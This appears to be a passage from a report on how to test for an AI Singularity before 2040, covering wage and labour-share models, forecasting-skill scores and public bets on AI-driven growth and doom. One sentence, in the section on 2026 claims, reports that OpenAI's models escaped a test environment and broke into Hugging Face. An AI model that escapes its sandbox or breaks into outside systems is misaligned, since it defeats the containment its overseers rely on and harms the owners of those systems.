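When everybody is augmented, the ratio can't be calculated because there are no unaugmented earnings to put in the numerator, even though hardly anything could transform human affairs more thoroughly. Shortly before that point, the ratio depends on who is still unaugmented. Adrian Tymes (2000), in *Re: Incomplete Singularity*, quotes Sandberg's suggestion that some people would stay behind because of their values, passivity or culture, even if they were free to join. If the last unaugmented people are monks who have never earned anything, the ratio is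 zero and the world passes the test, although the monks' earnings haven't fallen.

In the fourth world, the typical unaugmented person earns five times as much as today, and the world still passes the test. Many people would not consider that a disaster. The gap could still hurt unaugmented people, because land near a pleasant city is scarce however rich everybody becomes, and people earning $40 million could outbid people earning $300,000 for all of it.

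In the fifth world, ordinary pay has fallen by 90%, which would be a catastrophe for most families, but the world fails the test because the ratio is 2%. Chace's definition would include this world. A forecaster could combine the two definitions by also requiring unaugmented pay to fall below its 2026 level after inflation. That would rule out the fourth world, but the fifth would still fail because of its ratio.

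A hundredfold gap can only last if most people can't get augmentation or don't want it, because it is expensive, restricted by law or unpleasant. If a $200-a-month subscription multiplied people's pay by a hundred, nearly everyone would buy it. Competition between the newly augmented would then push their pay down, and soon few unaugmented people would remain. Cheap and powerful augmentation could therefore take the world from equal pay to universal augmentation without the ratio staying below 1% for long.

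### What AI users earn now

The closest thing to an augmented worker today is someone who uses AI. Economists learned long ago not to trust a simple comparison of such people's pay with everyone else's. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that Americans who used computers at work earned 10–15% more than similar people who didn't. Four years later, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a comparable premium in Germany for people who used pencils. Handing out pencils wouldn't have raised pay that much. People in well-paid office jobs were just more likely to use both pencils and computers.

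Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided much of this problem in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official pay records from before and after ChatGPT came out. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but the economists found no significant effect on pay in any of the occupations and ruled out an average effect of more than 1%. Counting only the effect of chatbots on pay, the ratio was therefore at least 99%, while the test requires it to fall below 1%.

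The accounting firm PwC reported a much larger gap in 2025. Job advertisements that asked for AI skills offered 56% more on average than others in the same occupation. Even if AI caused all of that gap, the ratio would be 64%. As with the pencils, some of the gap probably arises because firms that want AI skills may also pay well in general.

The Danish study is good evidence that early chatbots did little for their users' pay, but its data end in 2024, before AI agents could do hours of work unaided. It also covers people whose colleagues could use the same chatbot for free, and large pay gaps would be more likely if only a few people had access.

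### Wages after AGI

Economists have modelled what AGI would do to wages, but the main models don't include augmented people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Production needs both kinds of task.

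Let m be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) per worker, and a constant a the general level of productivity. With the paper's settings, output per worker is

Y = a / (m²/K + (1 − m)²)

and the wage, which is the output that one more worker adds, is

w = a·(1 − m)² / (m²/K + (1 − m)²)²

Korinek and Suh start with m at 61%, K at 4.6 and a at 0.5. The formulas give the following results, with output and wages set to 100 at the start.

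| Tasks that machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | As at the start | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | As at the start | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | As at the start | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | As at the start | 131 | 36 | 18% |
| 70% | Doubled | 163 | 156 | 63% |

If the amount of capital stays the same, automation raises total output but lowers wages. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining human tasks, where each extra worker adds less output. Once machines can do 82% of tasks, so many workers are competing for the rest that some return to tasks machines can do. An extra worker then adds no more output than an extra unit of capital, and wages stop falling. But if capital doubles while machines take over only a few more tasks, wages rise by more than half.

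The outcome therefore depends on whether people build machines quickly enough to keep pace with automation. As Korinek's plain-language summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), notes, wages can fall even if full automation never arrives. The original paper simulates four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise with it indefinitely.
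- **Full automation in 20 years:** wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18% a year.
- **Full automation in 5 years:** wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation followed by slow progress:** wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

After the collapse, the wage is about 36% of its starting level. Korinek and Suh also find that reserving enough jobs for people, even jobs machines could do, such as those of priests and judges, would help wages. Scarce minerals would hurt wages by making it harder for the economy to keep adding capital.

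One extension comes close to the earnings test. In it, workers differ in how easily machines can replace them. Automation devalues most workers' labour, while an ever-smaller fraction become superstars whose wages keep growing. If these superstars counted as augmented, the ratio would keep falling towards zero. But they might be ordinary people with unusual talents, and counting them as augmented would then treat natural ability as technology.

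Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that copies of an AGI could flood the labour market much faster than anyone could build factories and roads for them to work with, so each additional worker would add very little output. Its guess is that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below what people need to survive within twenty years. Even then, people could still live well on other income. Average wages have risen over the past two centuries despite a great deal of automation, but Epoch AI argues that no earlier machine could replace workers in every job.

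Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, seems more optimistic. He assumes that AI can eventually do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. A worker whose work would otherwise take a thousand units of computing power then earns the price of a thousand units. Wages stay above zero because computing power is never free, but they can't exceed the cost of using a machine for the same work.

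Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. The proof uses a hypothetical no-AGI zone, where some workers go on producing things in the old way and earn what they used to. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible because competitive markets have already made output as large as it can be.

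The two papers appear to disagree about whether total wages can fall because they start from different economies. Labour is the only input in Restrepo's economy before AGI, so his workers can go back to producing as they did before without needing anything else. Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty of machines. If those workers had to set up a zone with no machines, Korinek and Suh's formula would give a wage of exactly a, the level to which wages collapse after AGI. Restrepo's proof therefore guarantees workers only what they could earn without machines. Pay for someone who now works with a lorry or a laptop could fall a lot without contradicting the proof. Restrepo warns that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources.

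In his model, once AGI exists, nobody will pay an augmented person more than an AI would charge for the same work. The ratio can then reach 1% only if the augmented person's work takes about a hundred times as much computing power to replicate as the ordinary person's. Larger gaps are possible before AGI. If AI methods improve in jumps while computing power is plentiful, people whose jobs AI can't yet do may earn large but temporary premiums, while others suddenly lose pay. These gaps don't require augmentation, so anyone applying the test during those years could easily mistake luck in choice of occupation for an effect of augmentation.

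### The labour share as a replacement

Because augmentation is so hard to define, the test could instead use the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. National statisticians already estimate it, and the pay of the thousand people who earn $50 million would hardly change it. If machines took over nearly all work, the labour share would fall towards zero whether or not anybody was augmented.

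The labour share is also a better test than a count of automated tasks. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero over the centuries, yet by the paper's formula labour still gets about 57% of income in the long run, because what machines produce becomes cheap and people's remaining tasks become valuable. Similarly, machines took over most farm work, and rich countries now spend little of their income on farming.

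Restrepo's model gives a rough idea of when the labour share might collapse. Once AI can do everything essential for growth, labour's share of income can't exceed human brains' share of all computing power. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computers' capacity. If the computers' capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2025, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used for the laboratories' stock of chips, brains would fall to 1% of the total between about 2038 and 2042.

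That range falls on both sides of the deadline, and it assumes that AGI arrives in time, electricity doesn't run short, and AI needs as many operations as a brain. With more efficient AI, the labour share would fall sooner. The share would also have to fall far faster than it has in recent history. To drop from about 60% to 10% by the end of 2039, it would have to lose almost four points a year, whereas Nordhaus found capital's share rising by about half a point a year.

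Accounting changes can also move the labour share. Ireland's jump in reported output in 2015 sharply reduced workers' share of it, although their jobs hadn't changed. A worse problem is that the labour share includes the pay of augmented people. If they did all the work and everyone else were unemployed, the labour share could still be 60%. An economist could count only the pay of unaugmented people, but would then need the definition of augmentation that the repair was meant to avoid.

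The gap between typical and average incomes wouldn't need such a definition either. A wager in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* includes a clause about household income falling by more than 40% relative to the mean. This clause would detect a large rise in inequality, whatever the cause.

### Human pay against the cost of AI

The other repair compares a person's wage with the cost of an AI doing the same work. It more directly addresses whether ordinary people's work still matters, and it works when nobody is augmented. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms. This test has the same advantage, since we can apply it by finding out whether the machine does the job and at what price, without deciding whether it is intelligent.

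Suppose the test requires AI to cost less than 1% of the human wage. If an accountant earns $60,000 a year and an AI can do the same work for $600, firms will switch to AI until accountants accept much lower pay or find other jobs. In Restrepo's model, wages eventually settle at or below the cost of the AI. The world might pass the test briefly, in the years before wages adjusted, but it would then fail permanently, even though machines could do everything.

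Fixing the comparison to 2026 pay avoids this. The test would require AI to do a typical 2026 job equally well for under 1% of that year's pay, adjusted for inflation. For a job that paid $60,000, that is under $600 a year, or about 30 cents an hour. Neither a fall in wages nor the disappearance of the job would affect the result.

The test should cover whole jobs, including physical ones, because computers have done a clerk's arithmetic for a tiny fraction of a clerk's wage for decades. It should also count the cost of robots. It could use a hundred common occupations, weighted by how many people worked in them in 2026, and have customers judge the results without knowing who had done the work. Customers couldn't judge a nurse or a priest that way if part of what they want is a human being. Restrepo thinks enough computing power might make up for the lack of a human touch, since few parents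 would refuse the best treatment for a sick child just because a machine provided it. The designers of the test could leave out jobs where customers insist on a person, but those jobs might make up a large part of the economy.

Price is also a poor guide to cost when chips are scarce. Korinek and Suh expect that computing power might earn very high returns, possibly for a long time, before supply catches up. An AI that cost $600 a year to run could then sell for $50,000, because buyers would bid against one another for the few available. Investors might also subsidise AI so heavily that it sold for less than it cost. An arbiter who relied on market prices could therefore overestimate or underestimate the cost of AI, while using production costs would require access to the AI companies' accounts.

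## Why some say no dated test exists

The tests of intelligence, AI research, economic growth and earnings all depend on a Singularity showing up in some measurement on some date, and some people think it wouldn't. If the Singularity is the point past which prediction fails, nobody can say in advance what to look for. Others expect change to come so gradually that no date will stand out.

### The prediction horizon

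A test written in 2026 is a small prediction, because it describes something people might observe in the 2030s. If the Singularity begins where prediction becomes impossible, as in Bostrom's Unpredictability, then anything people can describe in advance must come before it.

How far ahead people can predict depends on their own abilities as much as on the world. A five-day weather forecast is now about as accurate as a three-day forecast was twenty years ago, because meteorologists have better satellites and faster computers. In the 1998 mailing-list debate among Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey wrote that the Singularity "is ALWAYS in the future", because the technology that changes the world also makes people better at imagining what comes next. By that definition, any forecast that gives the Singularity a date is false, whether the date is 2040 or 2400.

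Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He still used the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and he doubted that anyone would remain the same person through it. An embryo turns into a child, but few people would call the child an enhanced embryo. If Vinge is right, people who stay as they are would experience a singularity but people who change might never notice it, so an arbiter who asked both groups for the date would get different answers.

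In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compares the Singularity to the event horizon around a black hole and says it is difficult rather than impossible to see past. This softer claim is easier to believe, but it is even harder for an arbiter to test, since seeing decades ahead has always been difficult.

Bostrom objected in 1998 that the strict version makes planning pointless. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to bring it about in one way rather than another. This doesn't show that the strict version is false, because an inconvenient claim can still be true. But the objection does suggest that few people really believe the strict version. Vinge himself enjoyed speculating about the world after the Singularity, usually after admitting that he had no basis for it.

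Finney attacked the analogy behind the strict version, that superhuman minds will be to us as we are to insects. Insects may understand nothing, but a butterfly's instincts contain a simple model of the world in which large animals are dangerous. This model works on people because some of us do chase butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches live off us very successfully without understanding our affairs. People might likewise predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that matter to them, while missing nearly all the rest.

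Finney chose insects that have done well, but others have died out. The Rocky Mountain locust formed swarms of trillions in the 1870s and was extinct within a few decades, probably because farmers ploughed up the valleys where it laid its eggs. Its instincts had worked for a very long time but didn't prepare it for ploughs. So the analogy supports Finney's claim that some prediction would remain possible, but it doesn't show that those predictions would be enough to keep us safe.

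### Scoring a collapse in accuracy

The horizon view does suggest one test. If people are losing the ability to foresee events, forecasters should get worse at answering questions about the next few months.

The usual way to score yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score,

B = average of (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. To see whether the forecaster knows anything, compare B with B₀, the score of someone who gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of that quarter's events that happened. Skill is then 1 − B/B₀.

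Suppose 20% of the events happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time gets a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A team that scores 0.08 has a skill of 1 − 0.08/0.16 = 0.5. If its skill fell to zero, it could no longer tell likely events from unlikely ones. A test might require skill near zero for four quarters in a row. To finish before 2040, those four quarters would have to start by the first quarter of 2039.

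The questions need to be chosen as carefully as the formula. People tend to write forecasting questions about whatever is uncertain at the time, so scores could get worse merely because the questions had become harder. A better design would fix several hundred question templates in 2026 and reuse them every quarter. These might cover whether unemployment will rise in each of thirty countries, whether governments will survive scheduled elections, and whether wheat will cost more than it does now. The rule must also specify who is forecasting, because if unaided people lose their skill while AI forecasters keep theirs, the world is still predictable to AI.

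Other things can ruin forecasts too. A pandemic did so in May 2020, when economists expected the monthly American jobs report to show a loss of several million jobs and it showed a gain of more than two million. A long war or a government that stopped publishing honest statistics could keep accuracy low for more than a year. Forecasters already have almost no skill at predicting whether share prices will rise next month, because traders act on whatever anyone can foresee.

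The test could also miss a real Singularity. Its templates would cover elections, harvests and prices, which might stay as predictable as ever while superhuman minds did things that nobody in 2026 could have written a question about.

### Superhuman firms and gradual takeoffs

In the same 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan argued that superhuman minds already exist. He concluded that, as far as superhuman beings and their accomplishments go, "the Singularity happened already. Or we're in it". He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one. In his view, literacy, reliable contracts and a working price system let people combine into organisations that do things no individual mind could grasp, then split up and recombine for the next job. The chief executive is an ordinary human but makes decisions using a superhuman amount of other people's thinking.

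He thought that linking brains directly would transform individual lives but leave this larger process largely unchanged. Even if people dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", an economist might record only a modest rise in national income.

Sullivan is right that a firm can do what none of its members could do alone. But pooling minds doesn't reliably produce a better one. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. A firm is also limited by how fast its people think, whereas developers could copy an AI and run it faster. And if firms do count, the "before 2040" forecast is true for a reason no forecaster has in mind. A usable definition of superintelligence therefore has to exclude organisations of people.

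Vinge seemed fairly relaxed about how the change might arrive. His top-level list of outcomes had three entries:

- The Singularity doesn't happen, or isn't recognisable.
- There is a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden one.
- There is a soft takeoff, which he thought might take about a century.

The first entry combines two very different worlds. An arbiter would rule "no" in both, but in one the ruling would be wrong and the arbiter would never find out. Asked to bet, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity second. A gentle version, in which people and machines slowly merge into one global organism, tied for third with the amplification of human intelligence. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference saying that this gentle version had happened centuries ago.

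OpenAI's chief executive later popularized the gradual version. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that it was so far much less weird than one might expect. According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, the essay also described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which Altman distinguished from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. A takeoff that starts gently could still finish abruptly, so the calm of 2025 is weak evidence about what 2035 will be like.

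### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual change, but for different reasons than Altman. Altman thinks superintelligence is close and that life will absorb it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed a great deal over decades. In slides on the paper, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method such as the large language model, companies turn it into products such as an AI code editor, and people adopt the products and slowly change how they work. Each stage has its own delays, and a model's test scores don't show whether the product is useful.

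The following month Narayanan and Kapoor published a sequel, *AGI is not a milestone*, which argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They added a guide to the thesis in September 2025, and Kapoor was still presenting it in January 2026, as Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) shows. AI has since become far more capable, but global growth has barely moved, which is roughly what they would expect. Even Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which is mostly about how close the laboratories think they are, says daily life could lag far behind an intelligence explosion, because companies have to redesign how they work and people must learn when to trust AI.

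The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, because they may be gradual only at first, as when water warms steadily and then boils. A reader made a similar point to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, arguing that what matters is whether a new way of organising everything emerges, whatever the growth rate. Kelly agreed that such a transition could come "any day now", long before an intelligence explosion.

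Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI's effects will take decades is better understood as a forecast than as a reason to give up on tests. It implies that neither explosive growth nor a collapse in the labour share will happen before 2040, and if either did, that would count heavily against it.

### The claims of 2026

Several technology leaders have said the Singularity has begun. Axios reports that Musk had been saying so since January. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in March that AGI had in effect arrived. In May Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". On 22 July Musk posted "We are in the Singularity", and three days later Altman said much the same on a podcast. On 20 November an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Two days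 later, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk welcomed everyone to the Singularity again.

These men don't mean the same thing. Huang made a claim about AGI, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up". Hassabis called current AI agents a dress rehearsal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of them had defined the term, which is the best objection to all their claims. Without a definition, nothing that happened in January, July or November could have proved Musk wrong.

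Their critics have at least named conditions for a Singularity. Altman made his claim soon after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who said that in a real Singularity the AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself. These models, he said, were by contrast pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed his own claim, because Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk in November that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most teenagers learn to drive in about twenty hours.

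Bostrom suggested that a Singularity might be like the event horizon of a large black hole, which a person falling in crosses without noticing anything. The claimants and their critics might therefore both be sincere.

Neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He says the future always looks impossibly steep and the past flat on an exponential curve, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are. In his online book *The Technium*, Kelly makes the same point about Kurzweil's charts. If something doubles every year, its level seven years ago was less than 1% of today's, whichever year someone draws the chart. Only faster-than-exponential growth has a special date. Seth thinks people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight.

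### Dating by convention

Economists can date recessions well enough in hindsight. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research does this. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and it weighs employment, income, spending and industrial output without a fixed formula. In December 2008 it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. Few people had noticed a break that month, but hardly anyone doubts that the recession had a beginning.

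A good reply to the claim that gradual change can't have a date is that people can set one by convention. Evening comes on gradually, and astronomers say that civil twilight ends when the sun is six degrees below the horizon. Such a convention works better the faster things change. Suppose two people disagree tenfold about how large a quantity must become before it counts. Their dates are 67 years apart if the quantity grows by 3.5% a year, but 13 months apart if it doubles every four months. The choice of threshold therefore matters most when change is slow, and in that case many people would say that no Singularity had happened anyway.

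The reply is weaker on what to measure. Electricity transformed America, but the change could be dated to 1882, when Edison opened his New York power station, to about 1920, when electric motors supplied half of factories' power, or to the 1940s, when most farms were connected. Economists agree that recessions should be measured by jobs and output, and they have dozens of past recessions to compare. There is no past Singularity to study, and historians still disagree by decades about when the nearest precedent, the Industrial Revolution, started.

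A Singularity committee would therefore need to agree on its list of measurements before it began work, along with a rule for what to do if AI capability rises sharply but wages and output don't. If it dated each change separately, forecasters would still have to say which date they meant. It would also have to choose between dating a change by its start and by its midpoint, because by Altman's account the takeoff has already started, while a century-long takeoff would be nowhere near half finished by 2040. If the committee waited for three years of data to rule out a temporary spurt, it couldn't confirm a Singularity that began in late 2039 until late 2042, so a bet on the outcome would have to stay open at least until then.

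## How bets and forecasting questions fix a test in advance

People who bet on the future of AI have to agree in advance on how to measure the outcome, with someone who expects the opposite result and will check the terms for ways they could lose on a technicality. In August 2026, five people agreed on a measurement for explosive growth after two days of public negotiation on the social network X.

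### Fifteen percent by the end of 2033

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, before the end of 2033, American output per person rises at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year. Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. These are three separate bets at the same odds. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho, for a total of $60,000 against $240,000.

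The parties use real GDP per capita, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes every quarter. Let y be its value in some quarter, and let P be the highest value in any quarter up to and including the one a year earlier. The fast-growth side wins if

y ≥ 1.15 × P

in any quarter up to the last one of 2033.

Suppose the peak in output per person is $70,000, which makes the target $80,500. If a depression cut output per person to $60,000 and it recovered to $69,500 a year later, it would have grown by 15.8% but would still be below the old peak, so the recovery wouldn't count. To reach the target, it would have to grow by 34% that year.

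Only humans count as population. If statisticians began to include AI systems, and there were as many of them as people, measured output per person would halve. The side betting on fast growth could then lose even if the growth it predicted occurred.

The parties also planned for revisions. If a BEA release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they use BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Outside that band, the first release that meets the condition settles the bet, even if that happens in 2030. Later revisions don't reopen it, so an early figure of 16% would still win if BEA later cut it to 14%. If the result is disputed or ambiguous, for example because BEA has dropped the series, a neutral arbiter decides, though the parties haven't named one yet.

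These terms are good because an honest stranger could use the BEA's tables to settle the bet in nearly every case. Interpreting the result would be harder. If output per person grew by 14% a year from 2027 to 2033, it would end up 2.5 times as high, but the sceptics would win. If it were flat through 2032 and then rose steadily by 15% over the four quarters of 2033, the believers would win, although average output per person in 2033 would be only 9% higher than in 2032.

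Measuring output per person instead of total output could also change who wins. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, American GDP grows by 15% a year. If the population grew by 0.5%, output per person would rise by 14.4%, and the believers would narrowly lose even with the economy growing several times faster than usual. But Financial Express also reports that the economy in this scenario doubles roughly every four and a half years, which requires growth of nearly 17%, enough for the believers to win.

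### deBoer's seventeen conditions

The August bet pays the believers only if there is a boom. In February the writer Fredrik deBoer had proposed a much broader test. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years*, he complained that people kept describing what AI would do instead of showing what it was doing. He offered to bet Alexander, a blogger who takes rapid AI progress seriously, $5,000 that the American economy would stay basically normal until 14 February 2029. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer as saying he chose economic statistics because "AGI" and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition and let people change the criteria later.

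Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the list. deBoer would win only if all seventeen conditions held.

| Area | What had to be true for deBoer to win |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labour force; no occupational category down by half |
| Output | Real GDP no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over the three years |
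| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 share index down by no more than 60% or up by no more than 225%; inflation averaging between −2% and 18% a year |
| Companies | Median profit margin of the Fortune 500 between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| Professional work | Employment in professional and business services down by no more than 35%, and in five named professions by no more than 45%; median real pay in computing and mathematics down by no more than 60%; graduates earning at least 30% more than people who finished only high school |
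| Inequality | Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) below 0.60; top 1% with under 35% of income; top 0.1% with under 30% of wealth; median household income down by no more than 40% relative to the mean |

Alexander didn't accept these terms. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* reports his reply that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s, that such large economic effects might take a few more years, and that he would make the same bet for 2036. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that the bet was still unsettled on 18 February. deBoer saw the counter-offer as a retreat from a bold claim to a safer one. That seems unfair to Alexander, who had no reason to bet on 2029 if he expected AGI in the early 2030s. deBoer attributed the claim he was attacking, that half of all jobs would disappear within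 a couple of years, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The same limits wouldn't work over ten years, because growth of just over 3% a year would take GDP past the 35% limit by 2036 even without a Singularity.

deBoer's list is also risky for him because he loses if a single condition fails. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, all seventeen would hold only 17% of the time. Traders on Manifold gave him 61% in February, so they evidently expected the conditions to hold or fail together. The condition about occupational categories worried them most, and in a companion market on Manifold it stood at 71%.

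Traders also argued about what that condition meant. American statisticians sort jobs into 23 major groups, which contain 867 detailed occupations. Suppose each group or occupation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs within three years. The chance that at least one does so is about 2% for the major groups but 58% for the detailed occupations. The number of interpreters and translators, for example, might well halve while the rest of the economy barely changed.

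People also mocked the 18% unemployment limit as impossible to reach. deBoer replied that the rate had been about 15% only a few years before, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits that only AI would break. A large enough war or pandemic could still break several of them.

Kling thought deBoer had about a 60% chance of winning the bet over three years, but expected many or all of his limits to be broken within six or eight years. If Kling is right, deBoer could win in 2029 and still be wrong about AI over the longer term.

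### What four-to-one odds imply

The five bettors' agreement gives an "implied probability" of 20% for fast growth, and EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Kling also read the odds as four to one against. That reading is right only if a dollar would be worth as much to the bettors after fast growth as without it.

Let p be the probability of fast growth, and v the value of a dollar in the fast-growth world compared with a dollar in the ordinary one. For each dollar staked, the believers gain four dollars with probability p and lose one with probability 1 − p. They break even when

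4·v·p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/(1 + 4v)

| Value of a dollar after fast growth | Break-even probability at 4:1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

If money is worth half as much to the winner after explosive growth, a believer should refuse 4:1 odds unless they put the chance of fast growth above one in three. Paying out four dollars would also hurt a sceptic half as much in that richer world, so Ho could offer 4:1 while privately putting the chance of fast growth at 30%. A reader can't infer either side's probability from the odds without knowing how much they would value money after explosive growth.

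Economists often assume that a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. By that rule, v is about 0.87 in a country that has just become 15% richer than its earlier peak, and the break-even probability is 22%, hardly different from the stated figure. For v to fall to 0.5, the bettors would have to be twice as rich. They might be if they owned shares in AI companies or had good reason to expect the boom to last.

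For MacAskill, v could even be above one, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. Such a charity might do far more with $40,000 during a transformation than in an ordinary year, but the money might also arrive too late to matter.

The parties adjust every payment for consumer prices, which preserves its buying power but doesn't account for how much less the winner would need the money. If AI lowered prices by 30%, the $40,000 would become $28,000 and buy the same amount as before.

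Someone who expects explosive growth may also turn down a bet on it because they have a better use for the money. Yglesias (2026) says in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that some people who worry about AI safety recommend call options on share indexes that pay only if the market rises a lot. These would pay out in many of the same scenarios as the August bet, and the buyer wouldn't have to rely on a stranger's promise. But output could boom while most of the profits went to companies outside the index, so the options aren't a perfect substitute.

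### Payment in advance

When v is zero, the break-even probability is 100%, so someone who thinks the Singularity will leave nobody alive to spend the money would not bet on it at any odds. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms of the bet, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth.

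Doubling money in thirteen years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan therefore considered this mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. For the pessimist, it is a loan that he won't have to repay if he is right. Suppose that, leaving doom aside, he discounts future payments at a real rate r a year, so that a dollar due in T years costs him 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today. He breaks even when the probability of doom is

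p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

The probability is 35% with a discount rate of 2% and zero with a rate of 5.5%. As with the August bet, it depends on a number the terms don't specify.

In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity. Nobody would collect an ordinary loan after the end of the world either, so a pessimist who could borrow at a real rate below 5.5% would do better at a bank. Another reader pointed out that Caplan had to trust Yudkowsky to pay, and that Yudkowsky's credit might get worse as AI became more alarming. Yudkowsky warned against reading much into the terms. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, while Caplan kept winning his, and he wanted Caplan to be betting on human survival.

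In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes repeating the bet with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation on the same date in 2030. The loan runs for less than four years, so the real interest rate is at least 19% a year. Caplan says he has never met anyone predicting doom who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he suspects that people who predict doom don't fully believe their forecasts. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 30% would still expect a 70% chance of having to repay the debts.

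### Disagreements that didn't become bets

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the economy would boom before AI took over. Christiano proposed a bet in which he gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and feel that automation was the cause. Yudkowsky would win early only if the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first. Christiano admitted that paying someone just before the end was unsatisfying. Payment in advance might have solved that problem, but the outcome would still have depended on two opponents' judgment of the accounts.

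An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum broke down earlier. One participant, who expected rapid progress, offered to take $50,000 up front and pay back $75,000 if AI still couldn't do the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The job would be defined as it was in 2025, since engineers might move on to whatever AI couldn't do. He calculated the repayment by adding a fifth to the loan and then 4.5% interest a year.

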